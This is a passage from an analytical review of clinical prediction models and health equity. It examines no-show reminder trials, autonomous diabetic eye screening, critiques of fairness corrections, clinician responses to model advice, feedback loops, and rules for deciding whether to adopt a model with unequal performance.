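More records do not solve every problem, because all these methods assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the result. This holds by design in PowerED, where an algorithm chose the sessions using only recorded information. In the Medicaid programme, people made the choices. If staff visited members who sounded unwell on the phone, and nobody recorded how they sounded, home visits will look less useful than they are. Zhao notes that several estimators may agree only because they share a wrong assumption.

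### What counts as a good result

Somebody has to decide what the reward includes, and even a perfect estimate measures only that reward. If the reward is a poor proxy for health, it can build a disparity into a system that works as intended, as happened with the care-management software that predicted cost instead of illness.

Unequal reporting can cause this. Suppose the true answer to both interference questions is 5 out of 10 for two patients, but one of them habitually reports 3. In the pain system, that patient's reward is 0.10 higher, more than five times the largest gap between men and women in the simulation. The system may then rate recorded messages as effective for this patient and stop offering live sessions. If under-reporting is more common in one group, that group will appear to do well, and comparing average rewards may show no disparity or one in the wrong direction. Step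 counts have a similar weakness, since a patient who cannot walk cannot earn that half of the reward.

The deductions for therapist time can also favour one group. Suppose a 45-minute session improved women's scores, but not men's, by 0.05 compared with a recorded message. With a deduction of 0.06, the system would treat everyone identically by giving them the recorded message, but women would lose a benefit nearly three times the largest gap that Gajane and colleagues found. With a deduction of 0.04, women would get the long sessions. Whether the result was fair would depend on a deduction that an administrator set to save staff time.

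The consequences can build up, because the system learns from results that its own choices produced. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce its recorded benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even less. Zhao recommends making tests of different reward definitions a main part of any evaluation. If small changes to the weights lead to very different policies, the definition has a problem, and developers should not just pick the version that scores best. For the pain system, this would mean rerunning the comparison of men and women with larger and smaller deductions. Gajane and colleagues acknowledge that the deductions could drive the system's decisions, but they leave that test to future work.

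## Have systems in use narrowed gaps in access, treatment or outcomes?

Most of the results so far came from old records or simulations. A few health systems have also measured what happened after they started using a clinical model, mostly to choose whom to phone about an appointment or to check patients with diabetes for eye disease. In several of these studies, a gap in kept appointments or completed tests narrowed, but none showed that a gap in health narrowed.

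### Phone calls to patients who might not come

MetroHealth is a safety-net health system in Cleveland that serves many people who have trouble getting care elsewhere. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a call from a scheduler reduces no-shows, appointments that patients miss without cancelling. A model in the hospital's record software estimated each adult internal medicine patient's chance of a no-show. From January to September 2022, the team randomly chose which patients with an estimate of at least 15% would get a call on top of the usual automatic reminders. Schedulers offered transport or a remote visit to patients who mentioned an obstacle. The model did not use race, and the team had checked its calibration separately for Black and White patients.

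Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, an article on fifteen years of no-show research, gives the results.

| | Usual reminders | Usual reminders plus a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 2,982 | 2,858 |
| No-shows, all patients | 36% | 33% |
| No-shows, Black patients | 42% | 36% |

The rate was six points lower for Black patients and three points lower overall, so it must have been less than three points lower for everyone else. If half the patients were Black, for example, the rate for the others would have stayed at 30%, and the gap would have narrowed from 12 points to 6.

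*Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), a Case Western Reserve University press release, reports a 36% reduction in no-shows for Black patients. A fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of about 14%, so whoever wrote the release probably mistook the new no-show rate for the reduction. In the release, Tarabichi says that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone, and that automatic reminders miss people in a city where many lack reliable internet access.

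A larger trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia replaced the scheduler with an automated call. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) covered 59,994 patients with a high predicted risk of missing an appointment, over four weeks in 2024. It compared text reminders alone with texts plus a call that let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule. The calls reduced no-shows from 11.3% to 9.6% and raised completed appointments from 75.9% to 77.8%. Completed appointments rose most among Black patients, which reduced an existing gap. Penn then adopted the calls permanently, and the higher completion rate lasted through six months of follow-up. The team had earlier asked 186 patients why they missed an appointment, and the most common answer was that they hadn't known they had one.

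Completed appointments are a better measure than no-shows, because a patient who cancels doesn't count as a no-show but still hasn't seen a doctor. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight earlier studies, three of them trials of phone calls. The calls probably reduced no-shows, but the one trial with reasonable evidence on attendance suggested that they did not increase it. None of the three phone-call trials reported results by patient group, but a trial of text messages covering 158,669 appointments found no sign that the effect differed by age, sex or race.

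### What the model adds to the call

In the MetroHealth and Penn trials, the model selected the patients in both arms, so the comparison measures the effect of the call. It doesn't show whether the model chose patients better than a simple rule such as calling everyone who missed their last appointment. According to Flagel, no study has directly compared targeted with untargeted reminders.

Phone calls may help Black patients more than White patients even without a predictive model. A practice for adolescents and young adults began making personal calls in February 2017, apparently without using such a model. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* reports that over the following year, the rate of missed appointments fell from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients but did not fall significantly among White patients. The study had no control group, but the pattern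 is similar to MetroHealth's.

A model can clearly make calls more efficient by identifying the patients most likely to miss appointments. This matters at MetroHealth, which did not have the staff to call everyone. Calls there prevented about one in twelve no-shows among the patients called. If that proportion is the same for everyone, 100 calls to patients with a 36% risk would prevent three no-shows, and 100 calls to patients with a 12% risk would prevent one. Penn's results also suggest that targeting helps, since calls reduced no-shows most in the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk.

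Still, a call won't help everyone at high risk of missing an appointment. A reminder may be enough for someone who forgot, but not for someone who can't get time off work. A non-profit maternal health programme in India tried to predict how much a call would help each participant. The programme sends automated voice messages, but some participants gradually stop listening, and health workers can phone only a limited number each week. It used a restless bandit, a relative of the contextual bandit in the pain study. "Restless" means that each person may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls. The system learned from past calls how much a call changes a person's chances of listening, and each week it chose the calls expected to make the most difference. In a field study of 23,003 participants, which Flagel summarises, this reduced drops in listening by about 30% relative to a control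 group. The listening figures don't show whether the extra listening led to healthier pregnancies.

This approach works only if staff make the calls. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) reports on an English hospital trust that bought an American model for predicting no-shows and tried it in nine outpatient services in 2024. Staff called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients, depending on the service. No-shows fell significantly in three services, but all three were also trying other ways to improve attendance, and one of them had called only 3% of its eligible patients. In a second phase with four services, no-shows fell significantly in one, from 20.4% to 19.1%.

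The researchers watched the clerical staff and found that many were unsure whom to call or how often, and that some struggled with the software. In the first phase, the no-show rate rose from 20.4% to 22.2% in the same service that improved in the second. The team's statistical test assumed that calls could not increase no-shows, so it could not show whether that rise was significant.

A no-show score can also harm the patients it identifies. Some clinics use it to overbook, giving a second patient the slot of someone who seems unlikely to come. If both arrive, the clinic has time for only one. Groups with more missed appointments in the past would get more of these double-booked slots. Flagel describes an American academic health system that rejected overbooking on equity grounds and tried outreach instead, using a vendor's model whose inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class.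 *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (2025) warns that, at some thresholds for outreach, a hospital may fail to contact patients in some racial and ethnic groups.

### An eye test during the visit

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, often without early symptoms. American guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam for adults with diabetes, but the exam usually requires another appointment in another building, and many people never go. LumineticsCore, made by Digital Diagnostics, analyses photographs of the retina that staff take during an ordinary clinic visit. It gives a result during the same visit, without a doctor reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for adults in 2018.

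*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial called ACCESS. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, 35% of them Black and 47% on Medicaid. One group had the automated eye exam at their clinic visit, and the other got a referral to an eye-care provider and an explanation of why the exam matters. All 81 people in the first group had an eye exam within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second.

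The 100% exam rate is less remarkable than it looks, because the exam was the intervention. The system reported signs of disease in 25 people, of whom 16 (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but people just told that something is wrong have a stronger reason to go than people who are merely due for a check. Measured against a retina specialist's reading of the photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 had no disease.

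Before the trial, 22 of the 58 Black participants had never had an eye exam, compared with 6 of the 86 White participants. Differences in how long participants had lived with diabetes may explain much of this gap. Those without an earlier exam had typically had diabetes for 1.4 years, compared with 7.3 years for the others, and after adjustment only the duration of diabetes was still statistically significant.

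According to the journal's published *Peer Review File*, the team's draft said that the automated exam "entirely removed these disparities", because the differences between groups were gone by the end of the trial. One reviewer pointed out that this analysis pooled both arms, so it attributed everyone's results to the automated exam, including those of people who had only received a referral. The reviewer argued that a claim about disadvantaged patients requires comparing the two arms within those groups. The team removed the analysis and softened the claims, and the reviewer accepted the changes. The published article still suggests that the technology can help "especially in racial/ethnic minority and under-resourced youth".

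The published counts allow a rough version of the comparison that the reviewer asked for.

| | Had an exam after referral | Had the automated exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black participants | 10 of 32 (31%) | 26 of 26 (100%) |
| White participants | 6 of 42 (14%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |

These totals include one person whom the team excluded from the referral arm, which makes little difference. Black participants gained 69 percentage points and White participants 86. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the automated exam helped Black participants more. Black participants in the referral group did no worse than White participants.

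The reviewer also thought that telemedicine would have been a fairer comparison. Staff would take the same photographs in the clinic and a person elsewhere would read them, which would separate the effect of the model from that of having a camera in the clinic. A Rwandan trial, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy, came close to this. Among 275 patients who needed a referral, some got the automated result immediately and others waited for a human grader. The immediate result raised attendance at the referral visit from 39.6% to 51.5%. This suggests that faster results alone increase attendance, although the p-value of 0.048 leaves room for doubt. Men were more likely to attend than women.

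The follow-up study, ACCESS2, enrolled 380 young people and had no control group. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Eye Exams Mitigates Disparities in Screening Completion* (Patel, Bromberger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 81.6% of White participants and 62.0% of the others had previously had an eye exam. After the clinics offered the automated exam, 99% and 98% completed one. Almost everyone, whatever their group, accepts the test when it takes place at a visit they are already making. But the earlier rates come from ordinary care and the later ones from a study designed to give people the exam, so the effect is likely to be smaller in a busy clinic.

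### Which gap shrank at Johns Hopkins

The largest study in ordinary care covers more than 17,000 adults with diabetes. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a Baltimore health system, began installing LumineticsCore in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) compared yearly rates of testing, by automated or conventional exam, in 2019 and 2021 at clinics with and without the system. After they weighted patients to make the clinics comparable, testing rose 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with the system (95% interval 5.2 to 10.1).

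The clinics were not assigned at random, and the pandemic fell between the two years. But testing hardly changed at the other clinics, and it is hard to think of what besides the cameras could explain such a large rise at the clinics that got them. The evidence on gaps between groups is weaker. The table shows testing rates at the clinics with the system.

| Group | Patients in 2019 | Tested in 2019 | Tested in 2021 |
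| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2,606 | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| White | 2,411 | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Asian | 190 | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Medicaid | 295 | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Commercial and other insurance | 2,823 | 43.1% | 52.5% |
| Prefers English | 5,393 | 46.1% | 54.7% |
| Prefers another language | 112 | 45.5% | 47.7% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap in testing rates between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. There were only 190 Asian patients in 2019, so chance alone could have moved their rate by about seven points either way. Black and White patients, the two large groups, started with almost the same rate. In the team's model, testing then rose by 12.2 points among Black patients and 5.8 among White patients, which opened a gap of about six points in favour of Black patients. At the clinics without the system, the rate among Black patients fell by 0.6 points.

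The team also highlighted the largest gap in each category in 2019. This choice matters because, when groups are small, the size of the largest gap is usually partly due to chance, and the gap tends to shrink when measured again. The largest racial gap was between 25 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 15 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. The rate among Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients rose by 19 points, the biggest improvement of any racial group, but this was a change from 4 of 15 patients in 2019 to 6 of 13 in 2021.

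The result for Medicaid is more convincing. The gap between people on Medicaid and those with commercial or other insurance narrowed from 12.9 points to 8.7, while testing of Medicaid patients fell at the clinics without the system. But people who preferred a language other than English started level with English speakers and ended seven points behind, and Hispanic patients went from level with others to almost six points behind. Both groups were small enough that these changes could be due to chance. The test also depends on a quick explanation during a visit, so it might plausibly work less well for patients who need an interpreter.

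Michael Abràmoff, who co-wrote this study and both ACCESS studies, is a director of and investor in Digital Diagnostics. The disclosures appear in Patel and colleagues' abstract and in a Johns Hopkins Medicine news release, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). His interest in the company is a reason to check which comparisons the articles put first, though not to doubt the counts. The rise in testing is well supported, but the claim about equity depends much more on which groups one compares.

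### Clinics that can't afford the camera

A system that narrows gaps within the clinics that have it can still widen them across a country if richer clinics get it first. But at Johns Hopkins, the clinics with the system served poorer patients, whose mean household income was $63,400 in 2019, compared with $90,200 at the other clinics. Elsewhere, clinics that serve poor, rural and minority communities have been slower to adopt automated eye exams, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. They blame the cost of the tabletop camera, the space it takes up and the work it adds.

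They responded with a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye and captures less of the retina. In a trial with 626 participants at eight primary care sites, it detected 81.5% of people with the disease. The tabletop version had detected 87.2% in its own earlier trial. At those rates, the tabletop test would find 872 of every 1,000 people with the disease. The handheld test would have to reach about 1,070 to find as many, so it would find more cases if it raised the number of people tested by more than 7%.

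That seems a low bar, but missed cases harm individual patients. The handheld system missed 14 of 60 eyes with disease that threatened vision. Expert readers reading the same photographs missed those 14 and nine more, and Abràmoff and colleagues say none of the 14 needed immediate treatment. A patient at a poor clinic would get a somewhat worse test than one at a rich clinic, but that is still a gain for someone who would otherwise get no test. Refusing it for the sake of equality would be levelling down.

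The trial found no significant differences in accuracy by race, ethnicity or sex, though the p-value for a difference in specificity between men and women was 0.057. The article acknowledges that the trial's design could not show whether the camera improves equity. It also states that randomised trials have established that the tabletop system reduces disparities, which is a stronger claim than ACCESS supports. A better test may come from a trial in federally qualified health centers, the American clinics for under-served patients. Fewer than a third of these centers offer eye care on site. The trial's protocol is *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025).

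### From a completed test to better health

An eye test can save a patient's sight only if treatment follows. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists the points where the benefit can be lost: the test never reaches some people, the images are too poor to read, results come late, patients don't complete the referral, or there aren't enough specialists to treat them. Disadvantaged patients may drop out at several of these points. In ACCESS, the nine people who did not follow up after an abnormal result were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid, although the numbers were too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

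Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults with diabetes who went to Johns Hopkins' eye institute after an automated eye exam or a primary care doctor's referral. Of the 393 who came because of the automated exam, 64.9% were African American, compared with 44.4% of the 3,352 whom doctors had referred. These percentages appear to be shares of the patients who came, although Johns Hopkins Medicine presents them as referral rates. Part of the difference is presumably because the clinics that offered the automated exam had more Black patients. After adjustment for such factors, the exam was still associated with more African American patients reaching a specialist (p = 0.02). The researchers found no such difference for Medicaid patients. They call the analysis exploratory and advise caution.

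None of the eye studies followed patients long enough to see whether fewer went blind. According to the trial protocol for the health centers, 8.7% of Black and 3.6% of White Americans with diabetes have vision-threatening disease. If those rates held at the Johns Hopkins clinics, testing 12.2 percentage points more Black patients would reach about 11 more people with such disease per 1,000 Black patients, and testing 5.8 points more White patients would reach about two more per 1,000 White patients. The higher rate of disease among Black patients is also a reason not to regard the new gap in their favour as unfair. But the estimate assumes that the newly tested patients are typical and that the test finds every case, and it does not account for whether patients are then treated.

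The link between appointments and health is just as indirect. Flagel cites research in which people who missed many primary care appointments had up to three times the death rate of others, after adjustment for illness. Depression or poverty could cause both the missed visits and the deaths, so we can't tell from this figure how many lives a reminder call would save. The pain-therapy trial measured patients' disability, but it had too few women to compare them with men. The clearest change in treatment so far is the rise in kidney transplants for Black patients, which followed a rule change and involved no machine learning.

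### Who takes part in the trials

Many trials could not detect a difference between groups even if they looked for one. In *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) found 41 such trials up to October 2021, of which only 11 (27%) reported participants' race and ethnicity. In those 11, the median share of participants from groups under-represented in American medical research was 21%, with a range of 0% to 51%. In one trial of a model for detecting weak heart function, 94% of the patients were White.

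A trial has to report how each group fared, as well as who took part. The median trial had 294 participants. With 21% from under-represented groups, that makes about 62 people, or 31 in each arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in no-shows from 42% to 36%, as among MetroHealth's Black patients, a trial needs roughly 1,000 people from the group in each arm. Showing that one group benefits more than another takes several times as many. Few treatments are cheap enough to test on that scale, but reminder calls are, and Penn tested them on almost 60,000 patients in four weeks.

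## What does a corrected model leave unchanged?

Correcting a model changes its scores, but not how a doctor responds to a flag, whether the patient can get to the clinic, or why one group was sicker to begin with. Critics of technical fixes argue that much of the inequality in health comes from these factors, and that people can stop looking for it once the scores seem fair.

### The structural objection

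McCradden, Joshi and colleagues argue in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* (2020) that fairness methods assume someone can calculate how much bias contributes to a difference in health. But biology, prejudice and poor access to care combine in ways that nobody fully understands, so developers can't easily tell which differences a model should keep. If they remove one anyway, the predictions no longer match the world. Staff may then mistake fair predictions for fair outcomes, and the mistake becomes visible only in the long run, too late to inform decisions at the bedside.

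Suppose 12% of patients in one group and 8% in another die after the same operation, because doctors diagnose the first group later. A developer who forces the average predicted risk to be equal might produce 10% for both, but the first group's death rate would still be 12%. Surgeons would then underestimate the danger to that group, and a manager who looked only at the scores would see no gap to investigate.

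This part of the objection applies to corrections that move scores away from patients' actual outcomes, as some fairness penalties do. Recalibration and replacing a cost label with an illness label move scores closer to those outcomes, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But even an accurate prediction of 12% doesn't get anyone diagnosed earlier.

Ghassemi and Mohamed (2022), in *Machine learning and health need better values*, write that harms such as unequal performance on chest X-rays are "not an aberration or unintended consequence". Medical records come from unequal societies, and a model trained on them can automate the inequality. Yet they say that avoiding harm is "fully possible", and cite the care-management and knee-pain studies as examples of how the choice of data and label matters. McCradden and colleagues also call fairness methods valuable for revealing inequalities. Critics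 who raise the structural objection can therefore support correcting models while denying that a corrected model is enough.

### From a flag to treatment

Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the large study of fairness penalties on health records, makes a similar point in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*. He says it "might be wishful thinking" to assume, as people often do, that fixing errors in a risk estimate will also fix who gets the benefit.

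Suppose groups A and B each include 1,000 people with a disease, and a corrected model flags 80% of them in each group. Before a flagged patient gets treatment, a clinician must offer it, the patient must be able to accept, and the clinic must have room. At each step, 90% of the remaining patients in group A get through, compared with 80% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
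| The model flags them | 800 | 800 |
| A clinician offers treatment | 720 | 640 |
| The patient is able to accept | 648 | 512 |
| The clinic has room | 583 | 410 |

The model's sensitivity is equal in both groups, but 58% of the ill people in group A get treatment, compared with 41% in group B. The correction may still have been worthwhile. If the model had previously flagged only 60% of the ill people in group B, 307 of them would have received treatment, so the correction helped 103 more and reduced the gap from 28 percentage points to 17. Further work on the model could not close the remaining gap without harming group A, because even if it flagged every ill person in group B, only 512 of them, or about 51%, would get treatment.

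### What clinicians do with advice

In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021) found a gap between how clinicians estimated patients' risk and how they chose to treat them. They showed 840 clinicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Some saw a White man and others a Black woman, with the same script, clothes and heart tracing. The clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days and chose one of four treatments. Their risk estimates were about equally accurate for both patients. But 22% of those who saw the man chose to send him to the emergency department, as guidelines recommend, compared with 14% of those who saw the woman.

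Some of the clinicians then saw the average estimate of a few anonymous colleagues and could revise their answers twice. Their estimates improved, the share who sent the woman to the emergency department rose to 27%, and the difference between the patients was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who reconsidered alone barely changed their answers. Better risk information helped, even though the original estimates had not been worse for the woman. Because only one actor played each patient, the experiment can't separate the effects of race, sex and the actor's performance.

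*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same videos but gave 50 physicians advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Accuracy on four clinical questions rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. Because the advice improved accuracy about equally for both patients, the gap, which this time favoured the Black woman, hardly changed. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias in such decisions isn't consistent. With 25 physicians per video, chance differences between the two groups could also have contributed to the gap.

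Advice that is equally accurate across skin tones can also widen a gap. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked dermatologists and primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs. Each doctor gave up to three diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion and could revise the list. The model was correct about 47% of the time, with similar accuracy on light and dark skin.

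Before seeing the model's suggestions, doctors overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. But they widened the primary care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly. Groh and colleagues suspect that the model prompted doctors to consider diagnoses they could not rule out, and that primary care doctors knew less about which diagnoses they could rule out on dark skin.

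Primary care doctors probably still improved on dark skin, because a five-point difference is too small to cancel an average gain of nine points. So this probably wasn't levelling down, and patients with dark skin would probably be worse off without the tool. But a hospital can't infer the effect on patients from testing the model alone, because the same model had different effects on the gap depending on who used it.

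If the advice is biased, its wording can matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, with the caller's race and religion assigned at random. The clinicians had to send either medical help or the police. Without advice, they showed no significant bias. Some received advice from a model deliberately biased toward calling the police for Black or Muslim men. When this advice was phrased as a recommendation, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention.

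When the model only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference was significant. But for Black men the 95% interval was 0.76 to 1.65, so the study doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one from recommendations. Using flags also reduced the influence of good advice. An unbiased model's recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.57.

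All four of these experiments used invented or simulated cases. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.85 million real alerts in primary care at a New York health system. Such alerts often follow fixed rules instead of machine learning, but clinicians must still decide whether to act on them. Clinicians in the study acted on about 15%. When the team compared the same alerts and the same clinicians, the patient's race made no significant difference to whether clinicians acted.

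This is reassuring about individual clinicians, but the comparison would miss a disparity that arises because some groups more often see clinicians who ignore alerts. The mix of alerts also differed between groups. Relative to preventive-care reminders, Black patients got medication alerts less than half as often as White patients did. They may have been taking fewer of the drugs that trigger such alerts, either because their needs differed or because they were undertreated.

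### When decisions shape the next data

A model in use changes the data that developers will later use to retrain it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives the example of speech recognition that works better for native speakers. Non-native speakers stop using it, the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Developers may not notice, because the people who left no longer supply data.

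Another kind of feedback arises when a system finds cases only where it looks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses software that sends officers to places with more recorded crime, then learns from what they record there. Medical screening could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and a programme tests 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, finding 60 cases and 40 cases. If it divides next year's 1,000 tests in proportion to the cases found, it will repeat the 600–400 split every year, although the groups are equally ill. Dividing the cases by the number of tests shows that the rates are equal, provided the people tested are typical of their groups.

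The most dangerous feedback comes from self-fulfilling predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts a patient has a high chance of death. The clinical team then gives supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the record confirms the prediction.

A model can appear to perform well and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) illustrates this with a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment of cancer. Suppose that, with treatment, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% of those with slow-growing ones die within a year. Without treatment, 70% of patients with fast-growing tumours would die, but the rate for slow-growing tumours would stay the same. A model trained on treated patients correctly predicts a worse outlook for those with fast-growing tumours.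 Doctors who take this to mean that treatment is futile may withhold it from the only patients it helps.

Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 30 more will die. Yet if the two kinds of tumour are equally common, the model's AUROC improves from 0.62 to 0.75. A calibration check would show a problem at first, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will die, and 70% do. But once developers retrain it on the new deaths, it will predict 70% and look well calibrated. If fast-growing tumours are more common in one group, that group will suffer most of the harm, and comparing predictions with outcomes will no longer reveal it. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare deaths before and after it adopted the model, or run a trial.

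### Which hospitals check

Most of what is known about hospitals' own checks comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published an analysis in *Health Affairs* of 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of them used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. The 44% apparently includes only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, since another 29% had checked some or a few.

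The 2024 survey shows progress, though not everywhere. Among hospitals that use predictive models, the table gives the share that had checked all or most of those models for bias on local data.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Urban | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 37% | 50% |

The difference between independent hospitals and those in larger systems nearly doubled in a year, from 16 points to 31. In 2024 another 21% of hospitals did not know whether they had checked for bias. Nong, quoted by the University of Minnesota, says that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products "off the shelf". A model that was fair where its developers tested it may not be fair elsewhere, so poorer hospitals have more need of a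 local check but are less able to do one.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also defines bias narrowly, giving equal false positive rates across patient groups as its example. A separate question covers monitoring after adoption, but it combines "accuracy, bias or impact." A hospital could answer yes to both questions without having compared who got treatment.

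Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that by 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, mostly to draft notes from recorded visits, and 69% used predictive models. The 2025 questionnaire asked about bias checks on generative tools too, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. They found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were six percentage points less likely than others to use predictive models, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Patients at these hospitals are therefore less exposed to the models' faults, but also less likely to get any benefits.

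### How far redesign can go

Engineers can reply that people also designed the later steps, so a health system can measure and improve them. In the invented example, if clinicians offered treatment to 90% of flagged patients in group B instead of 80%, 461 people would get treatment. Raising the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would have the same effect. A hospital that counts patients at every step can work on the step that is cheapest to improve.

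There is evidence that redesign can work. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* compared two versions of a computer alert. Before the alerts, Black patients had 2.1 times the odds of being tested that White patients had. The version that targeted selected patients left this ratio almost unchanged, at 2.09. With the version that offered testing to everyone, patients of all racial and ethnic groups got tested at similar rates when the alert appeared. Phone calls, and eye tests during ordinary visits, have also helped patients complete care they might otherwise have missed.

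Small design details can change how accurately doctors diagnose with a model's help. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, doctors could click a button to make the model's suggestion their leading diagnosis. Moving that button from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care doctors. The team also tested an artificially improved model that was right 84% of the time. With its help, primary care doctors were four points more accurate than dermatologists working alone, which would matter to patients who can't get to a dermatologist.

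Models can also help to find faults in the care that produced their data. Ghassemi and Mohamed suggest that if a model makes worse judgements about Black women, a hospital should audit how its doctors treat Black women, and alert or train the doctors if necessary.

But this reply holds only if improving a step gets more people through to the end. If group B's clinic can treat only 410 people a year, a better model, more offers of treatment and free transport would just lengthen the waiting list. Treating more people would take more staff or another clinic, and a hospital's data scientists usually control neither. Health systems can redesign referrals and reminders, but they have much less influence over insurance, housing and wages, which affect whether patients can accept treatment and how many people fall ill.

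## Should known disparities stop a health system from adopting a model?

A hospital often has to decide whether to adopt a model that still works better for some patients than for others. Measurements can show how many people in each group would gain or lose. But people who agree on every figure may still disagree about adopting the model, because measurements can't determine how much a gap between groups should count against the gains.

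### Three models and five rules

Suppose doctors at a hospital now detect a disease in 70% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B. The table shows what doctors would detect with the help of each of three available models if each group has 1,000 ill patients a year. False alarms are equally common in every case.

| | Detected in A | Detected in B | Gap | Cases detected per year |
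| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present care | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 1,300 |
| Model 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 1,600 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1,550 |
| Model 3 | 60% | 60% | None | 1,200 |

Five simple rules for choosing a model give different answers.

| Rule | Models allowed | Assumption behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gap | 3 | Equality matters more than the number of patients detected |
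| No gap wider than today's | 2 and 3 | Widening a gap is wrong even if both groups gain |
| No group worse off than today | 1 and 2 | Present care is a fair baseline, and gaps don't matter in themselves |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 2 | Gains for the better-off group can't make up for a loss to the other |
| Highest total | 1 | A detected case counts the same whoever the patient is |

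A ban on all gaps would allow only Model 3, which closes the gap by levelling down. It finds 100 fewer cases in A than doctors do now and no more in B. Current care also has a gap, so a hospital that applied the ban consistently would have to stop providing that care. A ban on gaps wider than the current one would still allow Model 3 but forbid Model 1, even though Model 1 would find 100 more cases a year in B.

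The rule that no group may be worse off than today has the opposite weakness. It would allow a model that found every case in A and still only 60% in B, even if past neglect caused B's low rate.

Model 2 finds 50 more cases than Model 1 in B and 100 fewer in A, so Model 1 finds more in total. This depends on how many ill patients each group has. If B had more than twice as many as A, Model 2 would find more in total. If B is a small minority, its results barely affect the total.

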